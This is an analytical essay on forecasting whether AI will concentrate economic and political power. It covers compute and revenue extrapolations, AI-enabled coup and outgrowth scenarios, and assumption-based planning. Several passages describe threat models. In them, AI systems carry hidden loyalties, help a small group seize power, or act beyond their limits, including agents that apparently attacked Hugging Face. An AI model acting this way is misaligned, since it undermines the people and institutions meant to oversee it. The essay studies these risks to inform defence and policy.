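*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the growth in computing power. If that growth continues to 2030, the largest training run will require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford that, so regulators could concentrate on the five or ten largest. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the leading system in March 2025 cost about $7 billion. If that cost keeps growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, the hardware for the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion.

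This is also an extrapolation, projecting nearly six years ahead from six years of data. Belfield says the argument would be much weaker if returns to scale failed, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many sites. The $200 billion is the price of buying the system, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by renting, which spreads the cost over several years, although they still had to persuade investors to pay.

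Belfield and Gundlach et al. can both be right, because Belfield asks who can train the best model, while Gundlach et al. ask who can have one nearly as good. Three companies might be able to afford the largest training runs while thousands use models a few months behind. But open-weight models exist because companies that can afford to train them choose to publish them. If those companies stopped publishing, the lag would grow by one month for each month without a new release.

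A slowdown in spending would weaken Belfield's case, because the cost of entry would stop rising. But when Gundlach and colleagues modelled a halt in spending growth after five years, it made little difference to the gap.

### Extending a share of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to about $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion over 2025. Suppose both companies repeat those growth factors, about 3.3 and 9, every year:

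| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | 31% |
| 2026 | $67 billion | $81 billion | 55% |
| 2027 | $222 billion | $729 billion | 77% |
| 2028 | $741 billion | $6,561 billion | 90% |

By 2028 Anthropic would be earning $6.6 trillion a year, about a fifth of American output, and another year of growth at that rate would bring it to $59 trillion, well above American output. The last column looks believable even so, because the share rises quickly, slows down and never passes 100 per cent.

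The share doesn't reveal this because growth affects it only through the ratio of the two growth factors, which is 2.7. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $20 billion and Anthropic's grew 2.7-fold a year, Anthropic would also have 90 per cent of the pair's revenue in 2028, but with $177 billion instead of $6.6 trillion. The impossible total shows that Anthropic can't reach that share by repeating its 2025 growth every year. The forecast share could still be right, but the forecaster needs another reason to expect it.

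So far Anthropic has grown faster than the table implies. Its annualised revenue reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Reuters, citing one source, reported more than $65 billion by the end of July. Repeating Anthropic's 2025 growth factor would have given $32 billion by then. In mid-August The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion, close to the extrapolated $42 billion. On those figures Anthropic already had about 62 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue.

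Then Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion in late September, compared with the $49 billion extrapolated from its earlier trend. Anthropic would have needed about $114 billion by then to keep its 62 per cent share of the two companies' combined revenue. The $45 billion, $65 billion and $70 billion figures are all unconfirmed, and accepting or rejecting one of them can change which company appears to be ahead.

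The two companies have also counted revenue differently. When customers use Anthropic's models through another company's cloud, Anthropic records everything they pay as revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of such sales before 2026. The table therefore probably understates OpenAI's share in 2025.

### Testing a claim about concentration

Before extending a share, a forecaster can check whether the conclusion survives a change of layer, measure, market boundary and period.

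A company that dominates one layer of the AI supply chain can depend on other companies at another. Anthropic may be overtaking OpenAI in revenue, but it rents its computing power mainly from Amazon and Google. Those two companies need chips that only a few companies can package and that are made with machines only ASML sells.

Countries can rank differently depending on the measure. China owns about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but its organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 data. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models and is the source of Akimitsu's usage figures. OpenRouter is only one platform, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data.

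Market boundaries have an even larger effect on the HHI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Computing power used |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
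| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

The index depends far more on how the market is defined than on measurement error. If these five are the whole market, the index is about 2,200, which indicates high concentration. If the market is all the AI computing power in operation, equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s, the five add only about 330 points to the index. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, but even the top of its range would raise the 2,200 only to about 2,450.

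Some conclusions hold even when the market is defined differently. According to Akimitsu, one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI processors, which gives an index of at least 7,400. But Google designs its own chips, and Epoch AI finds that they are why it holds more computing power than any other company. They make up about a fifth of the world total. Including them leaves at most 80 per cent for any other supplier and lowers the index to 6,800 or less, though it almost certainly stays far above 1,800. Market boundaries can also change after a forecast is made, as they did when small computers undermined the argument, based on Grosch's law, for large ones.

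The choice of period to extrapolate from matters most when growth is fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next three quarters, it would reach $1.1 trillion by the end of the year, about 14 times what it would reach by repeating its 2025 growth. Epoch AI considers such growth almost certainly unsustainable.

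TSMC's dominance in packaging and ASML's in lithography are much less sensitive to these choices, although figures for a single date can't show how long either will last. The forecast that one AI developer will control the industry depends on all of these choices. Even if it came true, someone would still have to explain how a commercial lead becomes political power.

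## Scenarios in which AI concentrates political and economic power

Three recent arguments describe how a lead in AI could turn into lasting economic or political power. All three rest on the prediction that AI will break a long-standing pattern, such as rulers' need for soldiers or employers' need for workers. Each also depends on other conditions staying as they are, and critics have mostly disputed that assumption.

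### Rulers who need fewer people

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that needing so many workers restrains leaders, who have to convince them that the work is good or at least acceptable. Leaders would not have to do this if AI systems did the work.

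Replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems could make a coup much easier. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems replace all but ten of the plotters, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Real soldiers watch what the others do, so their choices aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

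*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, warns about military AI that obeys one leader instead of the law, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest models. Hadshar's profile adds slower routes to concentrated power. Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive because workers pay taxes, and they would lose that reason if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. People who depend on AI for advice may also fail to notice power becoming concentrated if the advice favours the companies that sell the AI.

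In her illustrative scenario, a fictional American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and rivals, including some in China, do the same within months. The American government fears that China will overtake it and puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another large developer, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 executives of the two companies effectively control the council, because their AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other members read.

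Apex is only months ahead of its rivals when the government steps in. Its lead becomes lasting power because the government merges the country's AI projects and nobody independent can check the council's advice. The scenario therefore depends at least as much on a political decision as on a trend in capability, and we can't predict that decision from a chart of time horizons.

The case for very fast change comes from a separate extrapolation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that better models let each unit of computing power do ten times as much each year. If both trends last until AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort will then be growing 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse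 call AI's growth 600 times faster, based on annual growth rates of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI's effort would double every 2.6 months and the number of human researchers doubles every 18 years.

Their conclusion does not depend on these trends continuing in full. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a feedback loop of self-improvement. Research effort still rises ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold progress back, but doubt that these would prevent a century's progress in ten years.

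MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption about institutions matters more for the distribution of power. They expect people and governments to keep roughly their present speed while technology accelerates. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The assumption is reasonable for elections and court cases, which run on set timetables, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose AI tools that would help governments decide faster. Even if they are right about the speed of research, one developer will dominate only if its lead over the others grows.

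### The arithmetic of a lead

Let L be the frontier lag in months and T the doubling time of the time horizon. The leader is L/T doublings ahead, so

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(L/T)

If AI progress speeds up, the leader's capability advantage can grow even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. The best open-weight models in 2026 lag the leader by about four months on average. If horizons double every four months, a follower with that lag has half the leader's horizon. If horizons instead double every month, the same lag makes the leader's horizon 2^4 = 16 times the follower's.

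But the lag may not stay at four months. Suppose the leader's doubling time suddenly drops from four months to one. A year later, the gap depends on when the follower's doubling time dropped too:

| When the follower speeds up | Lag after a year | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 1 month | 2 |
| On reaching the horizon at which the leader sped up | 4 months | 16 |
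| Never | 10 months | 1,024 |

Both companies would speed up together if the speedup came from something both could use, such as a published method or a coding model that the leader sells. The follower would speed up four months after the leader if each company had to build its own AI researcher first. It might never speed up if the leader kept a crucial method secret or bought most of the chips. A forecaster who keeps the lag fixed in months while progress accelerates therefore assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's steps. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed can't show whether this is true, because METR studied only one company from the inside.

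A horizon 16 times as long also doesn't give its owner 16 times the power. The follower may have more chips and run more copies of its model, and a government can shut down a company whose AI is better than its own. The ratio matters most when an important task falls between the two horizons. If breaking into a military network is a 500-hour project, a leader with a 600-hour horizon may have a decisive advantage over a rival with a 300-hour horizon.

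### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. When countries all grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that AI could change this. Once machines can do all physical and mental work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. In Forethought's model, output then follows a hyperbola:

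Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 10 per cent a year, and the other countries form a single bloc:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
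|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's share rises by only seven percentage points in the first five years. Extending that rise in a straight line would give about 73 per cent after ten years. Most of the change comes near the end, so the conclusion requires growth to follow the hyperbola until the leader's output has risen many times over. The formula gives infinite output in year ten, so actual growth must fall below the formula's path at some point before then. Forethought points out that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

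The leader also has to start with more than half of world output. In this model, countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so if the United States kept its share of about 25 per cent, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past 50 per cent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would put the American share at about 70 per cent. Eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent, so the comparison makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73 per cent. Britain is also just one case, and its share fell again as other countries industrialised.

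No country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, for example, it would have to recreate what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leading country would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and could make up the loss quickly if its economy were doubling every year. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

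Forethought is much less sure about technological diffusion. If other countries could copy every new technology immediately, both sides in the table would grow at the same rate and the leader would stay at 60 per cent. Forethought expects a lot of copying by default, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI might show a German manufacturer how to build better robots with its existing machines, but those robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks the United States would most likely do this together with its allies, by extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

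A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to become much rarer once AI does the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Such secrecy seems plausible for algorithms inside a data centre, but less so for robots, because anyone who buys one can take it apart.

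Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its model. This is a strong assumption, because it means rivals would not use force to stop one country even as it moved towards 98 per cent of world output. If they did let this happen, the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

A single company would find this harder. Forethought estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of capital could exceed that in nine months if its capital doubled every month, because nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years,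 even if nobody else's capital grew. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company would by then have AI well beyond human level. The company would still have to keep its monopoly until it had built all this capital, and today's leading AI companies are only months ahead of their competitors.

### Wealth when machines replace workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to gather in fewer hands, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or another shock reduces their fortunes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They explain that as long as machines need people to work with them, each additional machine is less useful than the one before and makes workers more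 valuable, so accumulating capital lowers its own returns and raises wages. If robots and AI can replace workers completely, accumulating capital no longer has these effects.

Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital reduces its share of income. When σ is above one, the share rises. Starting from a capital share of one third, which is within its historical range in developed countries, the formula gives:

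| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 83% |

The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, well below one, though he finds it plausible that AI will raise it. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that supports the low figure for the past, but they argue that σ will change. In this case, a forecaster who expects wages to keep their share of income is the one assuming that the past pattern will continue.

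If nearly all income came from capital, income would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation the income Gini would settle at a level such as 0.95, if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth.

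Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to rise further, because the rich will probably continue to save more and earn higher returns. One reason is that small investors can't easily buy stock in private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They suggest that this trend could continue indefinitely, but they add that AI might slow it by making private firms easier to value.

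A small difference in returns takes a long time to concentrate wealth. Suppose a family owns 1 per cent of all wealth, and its fortune grows by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 8 per cent. The family's share is about 6 per cent after a century, 50 per cent after 250 years and 99 per cent after 500. An annual tax of 1.8 per cent on the family's wealth would keep its share at 1 per cent. With a larger gap in returns the family would reach these shares sooner, but governments would still have to leave its fortune alone for generations. Trammell and Patel themselves describe a global, highly progressive tax on capital or its income as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, so their forecast, like Kennedy's, is partly a warning meant to change the outcome.

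In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that much more than the tax rate has to stay the same. He lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: people still own most capital, they can still make sensible investment decisions, and property claims hold however large they become. He agrees that the conclusion follows from these assumptions but thinks they are very unlikely to hold. In his view, if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all of it. If voters kept control, he expects they would redistribute the largest fortunes.

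He does think extreme inequality would last if a small group of people kept control of both the AI and the state. But then the group's political power would protect its wealth, and the difference in returns would matter much less. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might be used to "lock in a more stable world" in which wars no longer destroy fortunes. But property rights have rarely survived great political change in the past. For example, Russians who owned large factories in 1914 had lost them by 1920.

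### Whether everyone else stands still

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027*. In one of that scenario's two endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He argued that a world with such advanced technology could also clean indoor air, detect new infections early and produce vaccines quickly. People could use AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and their own AI assistants could protect them from manipulation.

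Buterin was writing about an AI that takes control for itself, but his objection applies equally to a company or government that uses AI to take control. In terms of the lead formula, he expected defenders to speed up at about the same time as attackers. He still favoured slowing AI down, and wanted to spread defensive technology widely instead of relying on one trusted developer to win.

Defenders have two disadvantages, however. They may have to protect millions of buildings and computers, while an attacker can look for one that they missed. They are also limited to the models they can get access to. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's strongest models were internal, and its customers could not buy them. Hadshar expects access to become more limited if models get more dangerous. One of her proposals is to give trusted bodies such as Congress and independent auditors access to the best models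 when releasing them to everyone isn't safe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even the leader will gain power slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods from putting them to use, much as Sarma and colleagues do. They expect organisations to take decades to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because a capable AI can do little until people give it control of money, machines or weapons.

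Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against forecasts that need AI and robots throughout the economy, such as Forethought's and Trammell and Patel's. It is weaker against an AI-enabled coup, which might need only one army to adopt AI, and Hadshar points out that a military rivalry could rush that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are also extrapolating, because they assume that organisations will adopt AI about as quickly as they adopted electricity and computers, even if AI can do much of the reorganising that adoption requires.

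Their argument is also hard to reconcile with Buterin's. If organisations adopt AI slowly, hospitals and power companies will be slow to use it for defence, while a developer can start using a new model in its own data centres the day it finishes training. Anyone who relies on both objections has to explain why defenders would adopt AI faster than other organisations.

### How institutions responded in 2026

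One of Hadshar's own reasons why power might stay distributed is that voters, journalists and civil society all stand to lose power and will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Events in 2026 were an early test of how quickly institutions respond to AI.

Some American officials responded within weeks. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the investigation began before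 OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into the attack.

Binding rules have taken longer. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in December 2025 but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. If time horizons double every four months, the best models will by then have horizons about eight times as long as when the governor signed it. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, The National Law Review reported, and the first will apply in December 2027 instead of August 2026. At that rate, time horizons would double four times during the 16-month delay.

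Also, most of these measures are about safety, whereas the three arguments are about who holds power. Axios described the Federal Trade Commission's investigation as one into AI safety. A duty to report accidents would not stop a company from buying its rivals or influencing a government's decisions. An external auditor could help if it were given access and told to look for hidden loyalties, as Hadshar proposes among other remedies. The year's events are fairly good evidence that institutions react to dramatic failures, but a company that gained influence gradually, like Apex, might never cause one.

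Hadshar warns that stronger government control over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Trump said that he would choose who oversees the accord. This oversight could limit or increase the concentration of power, depending on whether Congress and the courts can check the person he chooses.

### Assuming that the checks will hold

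People who dismiss these scenarios can underestimate the risk by extrapolating from the past. Mature democracies almost never have coups, so a forecaster who extended that record would put the chance of one close to zero. But throughout that record, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed the help of many soldiers and officials. If AI reduced the number of people needed for a plot from 1,000 to ten, as in the earlier example, the record would be a poor guide to the risk.

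Other checks depend on people in the same way. A strike works because employers need the strikers. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of American federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having well-paid jobs. Courts can order a company to stop, but they rely on officials to understand what its systems are doing and to enforce the order. A forecaster who expects these checks to work as well in 2035 as they do now assumes that employers, governments and courts will still depend on people as much.

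## How to find the assumption a scenario depends on

Forecasters seldom state the assumption that employers, governments and courts will keep needing people, because it has always been true. Military planners and intelligence analysts have developed procedures for finding unstated assumptions like this one. Anyone with a written forecast can use these procedures, even without data or a computer model.

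### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s, United States Army planners looked up to 30 years ahead by gathering data, extrapolating the trends they considered important, and describing the most likely future world, which they then planned for. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains an alternative developed by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American military.

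They consider it reasonable to plan from trends if the most likely world has about an even chance or better of happening. A world that depends on several trends continuing is often less likely than that. If five independent trends each have an 80 per cent chance of continuing, the chance that all five continue is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

Dewar and colleagues start from the plan instead, and ask what the planners must believe about the future. They treat each belief as an assumption, however certain it seems, because people in an organisation can come to regard an old judgement as a fact.

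Planners first list their assumptions and pick out those whose failure would force them to change the plan significantly. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these assumptions load-bearing. An assumption about an important subject may not be load-bearing. The Army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces and spent heavily preparing for it, but its plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because if they didn't, the Army would have to rethink its whole concept of how to fight.

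Planners then look for load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period of the plan. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters wanted the troops home, or the Soviet threat disappeared. The last of these happened, although it would not have seemed the most plausible. Dewar and colleagues therefore tell planners to ask what could happen and not limit the answers to what they expect.

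To collect such possibilities for the Army, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. An expert who asked whether the United Nations now had a serious military force evidently thought it might, so the team could collect possible changes without asking anyone for a prediction. It matched the questions with 23 assumptions behind the Army's plans and chose four pairs to study further.

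For each vulnerable assumption, planners name signposts, which are observable events or numbers that would show the assumption was failing. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a gas field in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas stayed expensive. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas to 35 per cent of their market, and Shell's planners worried that these countries would drop the limit if relations with Moscow improved. The planners listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which was an early warning that gas might become cheaper.

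A good signpost is hard to misread. In one of the Army's four worlds, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. When the United Nations sent troops to Croatia, the team counted this as further evidence that this world was emerging, but could not say how strong the evidence was. The United Nations never took over that role.

Finally, planners choose shaping actions, which are meant to protect an assumption or to make it fail if that would be better, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car if needed is a hedging action. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of its platform and by refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of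 six months earlier.

According to Dewar and colleagues, planners can delay an action if a signpost will give enough warning to complete it, or if they can carry it out quickly once the assumption has failed. Otherwise, they should consider starting it now.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Eight of the Army's 23 assumptions were implicit, so the RAND team had to infer them from documents and interviews. Dewar and colleagues looked back at a sample of the 23 and judged that only the implicit ones were arguably load-bearing. An audit of only a forecaster's stated assumptions may therefore miss the ones that matter most.

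Dewar writes that the method typically uncovers one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for example, he told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The man was surprised but agreed that they should think about a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

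People can also leave out an assumption deliberately. The Army's planners assumed that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which Dewar and colleagues class as a suppressed assumption rather than an unrecognised one. A company forecasting its own success may have similar reasons not to mention that the government might take it over.

One way to find a plan's implicit assumptions is to look at choices the planners could have made differently, because they must have had a reason for them. An army's decision to emphasise attack over defence reveals more than a promise to train the best possible soldiers, which any army would make. Similarly, a forecaster who uses the 50 per cent time horizon instead of the 80 per cent one is assuming that an AI that fails half the time is good enough for the job.

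American intelligence analysts use a similar procedure called the key assumptions check, which CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) divides into four steps. Analysts first write down their current judgement where everyone can see it. They then list the stated and unstated premises that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. Finally, they keep only the premises the judgement needs and consider what might make those fail. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the procedure, recommends using it at the start of a project, and again when a group has worked on a subject so long that its members may be set in their views.

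The agencies began to use such techniques much more after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RAND quotes the official inquiry's conclusion that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

Asking what must be true works best on one link of an argument at a time. For example, the forecast behind Kennedy's 1963 warning was that cheaper bombs would mean more nuclear powers. One link in that argument is that countries able to build a bomb will build one, which holds only if most of their governments want one.

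The negation test is to suppose that this assumption is false. If most governments that can build a bomb don't want one, the number of nuclear powers will hardly rise even if costs fall as expected. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption about motives. It depends less on the fall in costs, because the same forecasters believed that Canada and Sweden could already test a bomb within three years. The test shows which assumptions are worth investigating, though not whether they are true.

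An assumption about a number can fail by a little or a lot, so a useful test is to find the smallest failure that would overturn the conclusion and then ask how likely that failure is. Supposing that AI progress stops tomorrow reveals very little, because that would overturn almost any forecast about AI.

### An audit of one scenario

Here is an invented scenario of the kind that worries people who write about concentrated power:

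> The time horizon of the best AI model keeps doubling every four months, and the company that built it keeps its strongest models for itself. By the end of 2028 one AI developer can outmatch any government.

The audit has to start by defining "outmatch". If it means that the company is better than most governments at finding software flaws, the scenario depends on few assumptions. Here it means that the company could get its way even if a government, including the company's own, used all its legal and physical powers to stop it.

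If the best model could complete tasks of about 40 hours in September 2026, the scenario's seven doublings would raise that length to 5,120 hours by the end of 2028. That is about two and a half years of full-time work.

| Assumption | Form of continuity | Evidence in late 2026 | Result if negated | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises without sudden jumps | Smoothness | Large jumps are rare in past technologies | A jump at one company makes the scenario more likely | A new model gains over a year's progress at once |
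| Horizons double every four months | Constant rate | Roughly true since 2024, but METR is short of long tasks | At seven months per doubling, 5,120 hours arrives in late 2030 | Two METR updates in a row show doubling times above six months |
| Long horizons on tests carry over to real operations | Constant rate, on real tasks too | OpenAI's agents are reliable on its own tasks of about 16 minutes | The company needs many people, who can refuse | Reliable horizons on real tasks are still below a day at the end of 2027 |
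| Rivals fall far behind | None, because the lag has to grow | Open-weight models trail by about four months, and the lead changes hands | A government can use a rival's model | A rival matches each new leading model within four months |
| Governments leave the company and its suppliers alone | Fixed background | Investigations are open, but the main accord is voluntary | A government can cut off its chips or electricity | A government takes control of a developer's models or data centres |
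| The AI does what the company wants | Fixed background | OpenAI shelved a model that did not stay within its limits | The company cannot rely on its own advantage | Developers shelve more models for the same reason |

The original text states only two assumptions, the doubling time and the company's secrecy. The others come from asking what must be true for a long time horizon to lead to power over governments.

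If the assumed doubling time is wrong, the date of the scenario changes. At seven months per doubling, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be 640 hours instead of 5,120, but it would reach 5,120 less than two years later. Someone who disputes only the doubling time therefore disagrees about when the scenario will happen but accepts the rest of it.

If the assumption about governments is false, the conclusion fails at any date, because even a model with a 5,120-hour horizon is no use to its owner while the machines are switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so a government could try to stop either of them by pressuring the company that owns the machines. Google owns most of its chips, but its data centres still need electricity and stand on land that the police can reach.

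This objection also depends on assumptions, and the same test applies to them. Officials would have to notice the danger in time, understand it without relying on the company's own systems, and be willing to act. In Hadshar's Apex scenario, they fail at all three. The government might be unable to stop the company if officials failed at any one of these, or if the company had placed copies of its model in other countries.

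The assumption about rivals is the other weak point, because it is the only one in the table that requires an existing pattern to end. The leading companies have so far stayed within months of one another, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up doesn't show that rivals are falling behind. The scenario therefore depends most on a growing lead and passive governments, and METR's chart has no data on either.

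The right response depends on who is planning. For a legislature that wants to prevent the scenario, a shaping action would be to pass a law that gives independent auditors access to the strongest models. A hedging action would be to make sure that government agencies can keep working without any one company's AI.

Under the timing rule, a legislature should start now, while an agency that already has a contract with a second AI supplier can wait for a warning. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. In the same time, a company that sped up sharply while its rivals didn't could extend its lead from four months to ten. A legislature that waited for a signpost would therefore probably have its law too late. The agency could switch suppliers within weeks, but only if it had signed the second contract in advance.

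### Running many combinations

Negating one assumption at a time can miss cases where two moderate changes matter together. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described scenario discovery, a method for finding these cases. An analyst runs a model with many combinations of inputs and marks the runs that end in the outcome of interest. A computer then searches for a simple description of the conditions those runs share. Unlike sensitivity analysis, scenario discovery doesn't need to start from a forecaster's preferred values.

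The formula for an AI developer's lead, 2^(L/T), is simple enough to do this by hand. Three values each of the frontier lag L and the doubling time T give nine ratios of the leader's time horizon to the follower's:

| Frontier lag | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 months | 256 | 16 | 4 |

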